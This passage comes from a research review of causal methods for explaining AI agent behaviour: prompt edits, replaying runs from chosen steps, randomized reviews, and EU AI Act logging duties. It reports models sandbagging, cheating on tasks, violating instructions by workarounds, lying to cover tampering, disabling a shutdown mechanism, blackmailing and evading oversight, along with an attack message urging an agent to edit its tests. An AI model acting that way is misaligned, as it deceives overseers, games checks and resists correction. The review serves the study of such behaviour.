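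where p is the probability of the action and $x_j$ is 1 if factor j is present and 0 if it is absent. Every run helps to estimate every coefficient, which makes better use of the runs than testing the factors separately. But this simple form assumes that a factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. An analyst who suspects that two causes back each other up has to add a term for the pair.

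Järviniemi and colleagues studied unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models and 11 environments. They examined six strategic factors, which should matter to an agent that wants to preserve itself or gain resources, and six non-strategic ones. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, this division tests a long-standing theory that almost any goal will lead an AI agent to seek self-preservation and resources. The two groups of factors contributed about equally, so strategic considerations mattered but left much of the behaviour unexplained.

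The study also guarded against circular analysis, a risk when testing many edits. Of 20 edits that have no effect, one will on average appear significant at the 5% level. A feature that stands out in one batch of runs will also tend to look important when tested on the same batch. The remedy is to choose the hypothesis using one set of runs and test it on new ones.

### Mistake or knowing violation

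Suppose an AI company catches an agent deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was trying to make the program faster and didn't realize what the code was for, requiring a person to approve destructive commands may be enough. If the agent was evading oversight, it may also find a way around the approval step. Researchers in model forensics call a harmful action a mistake if the agent didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the agent knowingly violated the user's intent.

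The same action can fit either explanation, so investigators look for situations where the two predict different behaviour. *Model Incrimination* (2026) applies this approach to shortcuts taken by Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. The user asks the agent to set up a software library so that a type checker, a program that looks for code that mishandles kinds of data, runs before every commit (saved change). The agent must then commit a small marker file. The library already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks that commit. The agent can either fix all the errors or use a workaround that violates the instructions. It chose the workaround in 13% of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

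If the agent was avoiding effort, it should take the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly. If the agent had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when someone describes the situation and asks what to do, but it never did. These results support the conclusion that the model is disposed to choose actions that take less effort.

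It is harder to establish whether the agent knew that the user would disapprove. An agent that knew this might try to hide the workaround, so the investigators let it choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would reveal it. The agent didn't choose the narrow review more often after taking the workaround than after fixing the errors.

This is weak evidence of innocence. The agent may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to break a rule but not to conceal it. Such tests also need many runs because the workaround rate is low: collecting 100 runs with a workaround takes about 770 in total. In general, a specific prediction that comes true supports a hypothesis much more strongly than a failed one counts against it, because a prediction can fail just because the experiment was badly designed.

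Some cases fit neither category well. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described reckless behavior by models that broke into real systems during security tests and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two of Singh's co-authors, had earlier re-examined a case that looked like self-preservation. In the original experiment, agents solving a series of maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda noticed that this instruction conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the agents stopped resisting it.

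This result is expected if the conflict was the cause. It also rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear order in that setting. But it doesn't rule out a weaker drive that gives way to a firm enough order, because the edit strengthened the order as well as resolving the conflict. A more revealing edit would remove the conflict without adding an order, for example by triggering the shutdown when no problems remain.

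### Edits that miss their target

An investigator can edit a sentence directly, but often wants to test how the agent's interpretation of its situation affects its actions. An edit may fail to change that interpretation, or may change something else along with it.

Singh and colleagues encountered the first problem in a case of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Before taking an arithmetic test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 read a document stating that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would instead train it to forget arithmetic. R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it had taken the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

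The obvious edit was to state that the test was meant to measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning often mentioned this statement and then gave reasons to sandbag anyway. Two more thorough sets of edits reduced the rate to between 4% and 6% without telling R1 to do its best. One made the document read less like an instruction. The other moved the passage about consequences into a change log, with a note that the developers had not wanted the model to see it. If the investigators had stopped after the first edit, they would have concluded that the misunderstanding accounted for less than half of the sandbagging.

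The second problem arose in a guessing game. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the number. To test whether the agent cheated because it thought it was taking an important test, the investigators described the task as a casual game. Cheating fell to 56.5%. But the new description also made the agent more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop therefore probably understates how much the test framing mattered. In Woodward's terms, the edit affected the outcome by a route that bypassed the variable under study.

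Even the wording of an edit can affect the result. In a variant of the funding email, the client used the surveillance to relocate people for infrastructure projects. Whistleblowing fell from 62% to 33% with a general statement that this was lawful, but only to 46% with a statement citing specific laws. Singh and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

They recommend reading the agent's reasoning before and after each edit to check whether its interpretation changed as intended. This check can mislead, because the written reasoning may not include what the action depended on. They also recommend testing a hypothesis with several dissimilar edits, which are unlikely to share a side effect. *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because there is no record of the true motive to check against.

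### What it means when the behaviour disappears

Singh and colleagues tried their two sets of edits on o3, an OpenAI model, and its sandbagging fell from 31.6% to zero. They wrote that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the sandbagging in both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that one can almost always find some combination of edits that makes a bad behaviour disappear, and that a company that caught a model sandbagging should not be reassured by finding one.

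For his own evidence, he varied the consequences of a high score. With several prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged when a high score meant that it would lose its knowledge or not be deployed. It did not sandbag to a statistically significant degree when a high score had unrelated consequences. A misunderstanding caused by the word "deployed" could not explain this pattern. Singh and colleagues accepted that the new data answered their objection to the earlier study, and said they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They added that they had not searched through many edits to get the result, since they had developed both sets on R1 and then applied them once to o3.

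The two findings are compatible, because o3 may have sandbagged only when the instructions were ambiguous and a high score also threatened its deployment or knowledge. Either removing the ambiguity or changing the consequences would then stop the behaviour. An edit that stops a behaviour identifies one condition the behaviour needed, but it may have needed others just as much, and one of those may be more worrying.

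### When the agent suspects a test

Most of these experiments use invented companies and documents, and the agent may notice. In fewer than 10% of runs in the funding-email study, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. It blew the whistle about as often in those runs as in the others. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that suspicion did not affect its behaviour, and excluded the runs with voiced suspicion from their analysis.

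Critics reply that a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. If the agent always suspected a test but only sometimes mentioned it, runs with and without the remark would look the same even if suspicion had a large effect. The comparison is also observational, because the agent, not the investigator, determined which runs contained the remark.

Excluding runs creates another risk, because an edit can change which runs are excluded. With at most 10% of runs missing, the true rate would lie between 58.5% and 68.5% with the original documents, and between 31.5% and 41.5% without the ethical content. Even in the worst case, the ethical content would have an effect of at least 17 points. Of the other single edits in the table, only removing the workflow sentence would still have an effect in the worst case, and that effect would be less than 3 points. The worst case is unlikely,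 however, because the rates in the two groups are similar.

Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognized a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then chose to misbehave. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model that suspects it is being tested will behave better than it would in ordinary use.

One response is to build better tests. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 environments and advises designers to rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion in advance. The prompt should also avoid pushing the agent towards the behaviour being tested. Hopman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail in a well-known scenario fell from 86% to 18% when they removed one instruction about pursuing its goals.

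### Motives and patterns

Some critics doubt that these experiments reveal motives at all, and they cite another of Singh and colleagues' cases. While taking a maths test, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which a previous instance of itself claimed to have replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the test form asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, it answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the investigators changed the note to say that a whistleblowing developer had replaced the questions. In other models, the same edit reduced the rate by half at most. R1 nearly always reported the tampering when the note said that the earlier instance had done it for fun, so it understood that the form covered the note.

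Singh and colleagues concluded that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self. But removing the note's last line, in which the earlier instance wrote that it hoped R1 would understand, greatly reduced the deception. The critics think the note triggered a pattern of reasoning rather than revealing a stable desire for consistency, and that a slightly different note would have triggered a different pattern. They think investigators should ask which patterns an environment triggers and how easily small changes disrupt them.

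Researchers in model forensics partly accept this. They use "motive" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, without claiming that the model has human-like desires. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes much of current systems' misbehaviour to "subconscious" drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning, and doubts that the systems are pursuing coherent goals. It still describes the problem as serious, so finding that misbehaviour comes from a pattern rather than a plan is not necessarily reassuring.

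Under this definition, whether R1 has a motive depends on how well the supposed motive predicts its behaviour in new situations. R1's preference for its earlier self's example passed a modest test of this kind, because it also appeared when the note gave other reasons for the tampering, such as preventing surveillance. DeepSeek v3.2 was less predictable. Whether it was more willing to cover for a developer or for its earlier self depended on the reason for the tampering. Singh and colleagues said they would have little confidence in predicting its behaviour with a combination they had not tried.

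## Replaying a recorded run from a chosen step

An investigator can replay a recorded run by restoring the situation just before a chosen step and letting the agent continue from there. This helps when the puzzling action came late in the run, such as fifty steps in. Editing the prompt is of limited use in that case because it means starting a new run. Agents behave partly at random, so the new run may never reach the situation in which the agent acted.

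### The procedure

To test step k, the investigator does the following:

1. Restore the agent's messages and its environment to their state just before step k.
2. Change one thing, such as the action $a_k$.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, K times.
4. Restore the same point again, keep the original action, let the agent continue K times, and compare the outcomes.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged continuations in part 4 a placebo. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation j succeeds and 0 when it fails, the estimated effect of replacing $a_k$ with $a'$ is

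$$\hat\rho(k,a') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y_j(k,a') - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y_j(k,a_k).$$

Without the placebo, an investigator would credit the change with successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt.

Canale and Soulis use five continuations per version (K = 5), which is enough to estimate an average over many runs but too few to judge a single run. Suppose the changed version succeeds in two of five continuations and the placebo in none. If the change had no effect, two successes among ten continuations would both fall in the changed group 22% of the time.

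### Five things to change

Shah defines five operations on a step. The table applies them to the refund run.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the agent decide again whether to refund |
| Force an action | Make the agent decline |
| Replace a tool result | Have the order lookup return "already refunded" |
| Edit the history | Delete the planted sentence from the messages |
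| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

Redrawing and forcing can give very different estimates of the same step's effect. Suppose the agent pays in 99 of 100 continuations when the investigator keeps its decision to refund, and in 8 of 100 when the investigator forces it to decline. Forcing then gives an effect of 91 percentage points. If the investigator instead redraws the decision, and the agent chooses to refund about 90% of the time, it pays in about 90 of 100 continuations and the effect is only 9 points. The decision strongly affects whether the agent pays, but the agent would usually make it again, so the investigator should check earlier steps for what made it so likely.

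Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, redrawing that action shows an effect of exactly zero, however decisive it was. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action. Redrawing also lets every later step come out differently, so an early step can appear to matter only because a later one does, a problem that any method of dividing responsibility among steps has to address.

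Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to edit the history besides deleting text: correcting the agent's earlier errors, attributing the same words to a different speaker, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. In one experiment they cite, Chen and colleagues took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

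Such edits need care when the agent has already changed something outside its messages. If an investigator deletes the refund from the messages after the payment has gone through, the messages contradict the payment records, which could not happen in a real run. To estimate the total effect of the refund, the investigator has to replay the run from before the payment, or change the messages and the records together.

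Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. It identified the right steps in those models, but that does not show how well it works on real agents.

### What replay systems have found

*AgenTracer* uses replay to label failed runs. It replaces actions with guidance from an oracle, a source that has access to the correct solution, and looks for the step where this makes the run succeed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan. A model proposes what went wrong in each trial, and the system edits the plan or an instruction and continues from there. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model write up to three small corrections to each step, and counts the step as a cause if any of them leads to success.

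Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, study conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. Their method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the assistant's replies with the word "Acknowledged", then replays the user's recorded messages and has the model write new replies.

| System | What it changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | One action, using an oracle | Over 2,000 labelled failures, used to train a small model to find mistakes in logs |
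| DoVer | A plan or an instruction to another agent | Turned 18% of failed trials on AssistantBench, 28% on GAIA and 49% on GSMPlus into successes |
| CausalFlow | One step, with up to three corrections | Repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) |
| Turn Surgery | One earlier reply | At least one edit helped in 151 of 237 selected conversations (63.7%) |
| ReplayRCA | One action, chosen by a model that has read the log | Raised success by up to 51.3 points compared with the placebo |

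These percentages do not rank the systems, because the tasks differ and so does what counts as a success.

CausalFlow's figure is also less direct than it looks, because on its two web-browsing benchmarks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody executed the run. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs on each benchmark by hand and confirmed about 91% and 86%. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one browsing benchmark and 6 on the other. On programming tasks, where the system executed the repairs, it fixed 41.2% of failures. A simpler method that had the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer fixed 80.3%, although with larger edits, so a high repair rate doesn't require knowing which step was at fault.

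Turn Surgery compares its edited replays with the original score instead of an unedited replay. Li and colleagues chose conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and tested about six edits in each. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Luan and colleagues in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.9% of them. At that rate, six unedited replays would produce at least one success in 35% of failed conversations. Some of the 63.7% is probably chance recovery, though one can't tell how much.

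Li and colleagues have better evidence from 2,973 conversations that they did not select for failure. Replacing all the assistant's earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. Among tasks with a simple pass or fail, the edit turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so the gain did not come merely from shortening the conversation. However, the user's messages stayed fixed, and a real user might have responded quite differently to "Acknowledged".

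REFLECT, another replay system, inserts a message describing the repair into a recorded conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that its developers also try placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which helps separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of any interruption.

### A repair is not always the original cause

A run can sometimes be saved by a correction at any of several steps. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 runs from the Who&When benchmark and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In one run, the agents tried to find a web page first by scrolling and later by using a calendar, and went wrong both times. In seven of the uncertain runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. They therefore judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it helps.

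A failed repair is also hard to interpret. DoVer treats a hypothesis as refuted only if the agents carried out the edited instruction and still failed. By this standard, it confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its hypotheses. It edits messages but cannot add abilities, so telling a web-browsing agent to search within a page does not help if the agent has no tool for that.

ReplayRCA does the most to distinguish real repairs from replays that succeed by chance. Its agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, handling late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Canale and Soulis kept only failures where the original action led to success in at most 20% of replays, and the average was 3.5%. This left 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Each of 13 models read the logs and proposed one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, but no difference between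 any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five runs that no model repaired.

Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the step where a failure became visible was usually a poor place to repair it. But a replacement that works may be compensating for an earlier error, for example by looking up a policy that the agent should have read 20 steps before. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures whether an intervention works, which may not necessarily identify the earliest cause.

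Another experiment tested whether models could prevent failures. The supervising model watched each run without knowing how it would end, and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five models at supervising live ones, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

### Randomizing interventions during runs

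A company deciding when to have its agent's work checked needs to know how much checks help on average. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, estimate this without replaying any runs. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a virtual coin toss determines whether the call goes ahead or a stronger model reviews it first. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The run then continues, with a new toss at each later call.

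For a given kind of call, such as order cancellations, the basic estimate is the average outcome after reviewed calls minus the average outcome after unreviewed ones. Confounders are ruled out because a coin toss decides which calls are reviewed. Sawarni and colleagues also use a statistical model to predict outcomes from the run so far. This can make the estimate more precise even if the model is wrong.

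The same runs can help to answer three questions:

- What does reviewing this cancellation achieve if later reviews remain random?
- What does it achieve if nobody reviews any later call?
- What would the company gain by reviewing every cancellation and nothing else?

The first question can be answered directly from the data. The others are harder because few runs happen to follow the required pattern. For example, if ten calls remain, only one run in 1,024 will have no further review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review depends on the run's history, and the answers can be wrong if the model is wrong. They tested this approach by running each of nine review policies 456 times on a simulated retail help desk. For eight of the nine, the measured gain fell within the interval estimated from 2,280 randomized runs.

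Averages over broad categories could hide useful differences. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect overall, but reviewing lookups of account details helped. On a simulated phone, reviewing another agent's time calculations raised its score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that category, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But the phone study had 49 overlapping groups of calls, so about two would have intervals that exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect.

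In another experiment, a coding agent that had failed a set of tests was randomly sent either a neutral note or an attack, which was a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The attack raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) when one attempt remained. The intervals overlap, so the attack may not really have become more effective as the agent ran out of attempts.

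Randomization works with real tools and irreversible actions, since nobody has to restore an earlier state. But a company can randomize only between options it is willing to accept, and few companies would leave half of their largest payments unchecked. The results also concern type causation, so they can't show whether a review would have prevented a particular improper refund.

### How a replay can depart from the original

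Replaying a particular run requires restoring the relevant conditions, and a transcript seldom contains all of them. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, identify hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as the main obstacles. A web page may have changed since the original run, and a repeated call to the payment tool could pay the customer twice. An investigator can supply the recorded reply when the agent repeats a recorded call. If the agent makes a new call, there is no recorded reply, and a simulated one may be wrong. Shah uses only simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

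The model can also answer the same prompt differently, even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and developers often set it to zero so that the model always picks the most probable one. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd.

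This happens because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may change. When He and Thinking Machines Lab used software whose results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

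Users of a hosted model usually can't ensure that identical requests get identical answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model, with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable answers matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but such variation affects published results too. Li and colleagues reran 60 of their strongest edits twice at temperature zero. The original run and both reruns agreed on whether the edit helped, harmed or changed nothing in only 43 cases (72%).

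Shah's response is to measure how often a replay reproduces the original actions, and to compare distributions of outcomes instead of single runs.

### Identical snapshots, different futures

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring an identical copy of an environment is enough to reproduce what happens next. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills missing slots in a grid by calling tools. They replaced the agent with a script that always made the correct call, which removed the language model as a source of variation. The tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other, and the script retried after each failure.

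The researchers took snapshots at 24 points, covering six subject areas, two numbers of missing slots and two stages of the run. To check a snapshot, they restored it five times and compared hashes, short codes that change if any of the stored data change. The check looked reliable, since every snapshot passed with tool failures switched off and the check caught all 45 errors they planted in the stored data.

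They then switched the failures on and compared restored copies with the original run as it continued. The table shows how many of the 24 continuations departed from the original.

| How they reached the starting point | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the beginning, same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded steps executed again, same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot restored, same random seed | 9 | 20 |
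| Snapshot restored, with the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the five copies restored from each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run about as often as they would have if their tool failures had been independent of that run. An investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was perfect.

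A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed sequence determined by the seed. The original run had already used part of this sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how much, so every restored copy started from the same wrong place. If the original had used 40 numbers, it would continue with the 41st, while the copies would use an earlier one. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference.

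The final score was the same in every case because the script kept trying until it succeeded, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, which could change the score too, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

Another problem occurred in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. The program kept using a copy of the database in memory, so restoring the saved database files had no effect at first, and no error message appeared.

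### A certificate for replays

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replay should publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely unmodified restored runs match a reference run. The reference must be the original run as it continued, or one rebuilt by re-executing the recorded steps, because agreement among restored copies is not enough. The investigator should set the required level of agreement in advance and show that the check can detect real differences.

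An investigator needs exact agreement between the restored and original conditions to say what would have happened in this very run, with the same random draws. To say how often the agent would have paid from this point, the investigator only needs a certificate showing that both conditions produce the same distribution of outcomes, within a stated margin. This weaker certificate may be the only one available for hosted models. It also fits Beckers's view of counterfactuals, which does not hold the random draws fixed.

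The methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT and Shah's, do not report such a measurement. ReplayRCA, which they did not review, comes close. Before each intervention, it reruns the recorded actions and checks that every tool result matches the original exactly. Unlike most real environments, its environment contains no randomness, so the replay can't lose its place in a random number stream.

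### What the record must contain

A company that might want to replay a run later has to store the necessary information during the run. Mahale derives the requirements from the calculations involved in causal attribution. The main ones are below.

| The record must hold | Because |
|---|---|
| The order and type of all steps, and which outputs each one used | The investigator has to know what came before the chosen step |
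| Full inputs and outputs, or hashes with the content kept elsewhere | There must be an original to restore and change |
| The rule that scores the outcome, without a language model in it | A varying score would blur the effect |
| A key from which each random draw can be recomputed | Original and changed runs can then share the same draws |
| The probabilities from which the model drew | They allow closer matching once the two runs diverge |
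| Versions of the model, software and hardware | Any of them can change the model's output |
| Whether each tool's effects are reversible | The replay must refuse to repeat dangerous actions |
| Outside data that tools read, and when | The data may have changed since |

Random keys add no overhead if developers include them from the start, but they can't be added afterwards. Storing the probabilities adds the most overhead. Neither is needed to compare distributions of outcomes. The snapshot experiment suggests also recording the position of every random stream in the environment, because the draws missing in that experiment came from the tools, not the model.

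The list is a proposal, and no company has tried to comply with it. Several companies, such as the model's provider, the agent's developer and the owner of a tool, may each hold part of the record of a run. Mahale would require them to use a common identifier so that an investigator can put the parts together.

### The EU's logging duty and right to an explanation

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness does. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and deployers (the organizations using the system) monitor how it works. As Mahale points out, the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A lender could therefore comply with logs that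 don't contain enough to replay a decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan could ask how the bank used the system, but the article doesn't cover which step inside the system produced its output. Mahale agrees that it doesn't require this kind of causal attribution.

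Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed Article 12 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Mahale argues that for those 16 months, people have a right to an explanation while nobody has to keep the logs that could support one. However, the same postponement covers the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

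Even after December 2027, the logs may be gone by the time someone needs them, because providers only have to keep them for six months unless other law requires longer. They have to keep technical documentation for ten years. European standards bodies are drafting a logging standard that may be more specific, but the European Commission's request for it doesn't list any contents and refers back to Article 12.

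Article 73 comes closer to requiring a causal investigation. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider could replay the run on a separate copy without breaking that rule, if it had stored enough to make the copy.

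## Dividing responsibility among the steps of a run

Replaying a run from one step shows the effect of changing that step. When a fifty-step run fails, people usually also want to know how much each step contributed. They can't learn this by resampling the steps one at a time and comparing the results.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order before making its decision, and the lookup has no influence on that decision. If an investigator redraws the lookup, the agent has to continue from there and make its decision again. About 10 of 100 continuations then end without a payment, the same as when the investigator redraws the decision itself, so the irrelevant lookup appears as important as the decision.

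This artefact can be large in real agents. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

### The point of commitment

Shah deals with the problem by resampling each step in turn and choosing the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. He calls this step the point of commitment. In the refund run, resampling either the lookup or the decision affects the outcome, but resampling the payment call has almost no effect, so the decision is the point of commitment.

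Which step the rule picks depends partly on how many continuations the investigator runs. If the agent pays in 99 of 100 continuations after deciding to refund, redrawing the payment call has an effect of about one percentage point. The investigator would miss this effect with a few dozen continuations but detect it with several thousand, in which case the rule would pick the payment call.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Nobody can confirm this by sampling, because no number of failed continuations rules out a small chance of success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker, testable standard. It defines the point of no return as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each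 point tested.

### Four steps with known effects

Mahale built a small artificial run in which one can calculate every effect by hand. It has four steps, and each produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that nothing else uses.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin toss.
- Step 2 is another unused coin toss.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

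The final score is $y = 0.5a_1 + 0.5a_3$, so the retrieval affects the score both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the score was 1.

Mahale compares three ways to measure the effect of redrawing step k. In each, $a'_k$ is a new draw from the agent's own distribution, and y is the recorded score.

The total effect with fresh randomness lets all later steps draw again:

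$$TE_{\text{fresh}}(k) = E[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k)] - y.$$

The total effect with the original randomness lets later steps respond to the change but reuses their recorded random draws, $u_{>k}$:

$$TE_{\text{same}}(k) = E[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\; U_{>k} = u_{>k}] - y.$$

The direct effect holds all later actions as they were:

$$DE(k) = E[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k,\; a_{>k} = a_{>k}^{\text{recorded}})] - y.$$

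| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unused | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, unused | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. Each then equals 1 in half of the redraws, so the average score falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval has the same effect on the score. Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 get identical scores on every run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate them.

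If later steps keep their original randomness, redrawing step 0 changes nothing. Redrawing the retrieval turns it into a 0 half the time. The tool call's recorded draw makes it copy the retrieval, so it also becomes 0 and the score drops to 0, for an average fall of 0.50. If the investigator holds the tool call at 1 instead, a retrieval of 0 lowers the score only to 0.5, so the direct effect averages −0.25.

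That direct effect relies on an unlikely combination, because the tool call would produce a 1 only 10% of the time when the retrieval is 0. The equivalent in a real agent might be reading that an order is not refundable and then refunding it anyway. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the held actions are, separately for the continuations in which the redrawn action changed.

### A decisive step that scores zero

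An unused step always has a total effect of zero when the investigator keeps the original randomness, but a total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was unused. In about one run in ten, the tool call's random draw makes it reverse the retrieval, so a retrieval of 1 leads to a tool call of 0 and vice versa. The score is 0.5 either way, so redrawing the retrieval has a total effect of zero, even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Running more continuations would not help, because the direct effect and the effect through the tool call cancel in these runs. The effect with fresh randomness is zero in these runs too.

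The retrieval's effect cancels exactly only if the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the score. Mahale tried five other weightings and never got an exact zero. But partial cancellation can hide most of an effect. With weights of 0.6 for the retrieval and 0.4 for the tool call, the retrieval's effect has a magnitude of 0.5 when the tool call copies the retrieval and 0.1 when the tool call reverses it.

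Mahale then compared Shah's rule with choosing the step that has the largest total effect under the original randomness. Over 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, while the retrieval had the largest effect in 52. In the other eight, the tool call had reversed the retrieval's result, so the retrieval scored zero on total effect. Both choices are defensible, because the tool call was the last step that could still change the score and the retrieval supplied the result that the tool call usually copied. A company that reports which step caused a decision therefore has to say which rule it used.

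These results come from an artificial chain. Mahale also planned to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight have the largest causal effects, but had no live system to run the test on.

Whether to keep the original randomness is a modelling choice that matters most for a single run. If an investigator forces a particular change and averages over many runs, the choice affects only how much the estimates vary, as *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) shows with simulated firefighting teams. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses shared randomness to reduce this variation when working out which actions deserve credit in the training of language-model agents.

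### Following the chance of success

An investigator can also get rid of the artefact while using fresh randomness, by measuring the agent's chance of success after every step. Shen and colleagues define

$$V_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{the first } t \text{ steps as recorded}), \qquad d_t = V_{t-1} - V_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the amount by which step t lowered that chance. For a failed run, the drops add up to $V_0$, the agent's chance of success at the start. Each drop is also what remains when the investigator redraws a step and subtracts a placebo that keeps it. The later steps are redrawn in both versions, so the disturbance they cause cancels.

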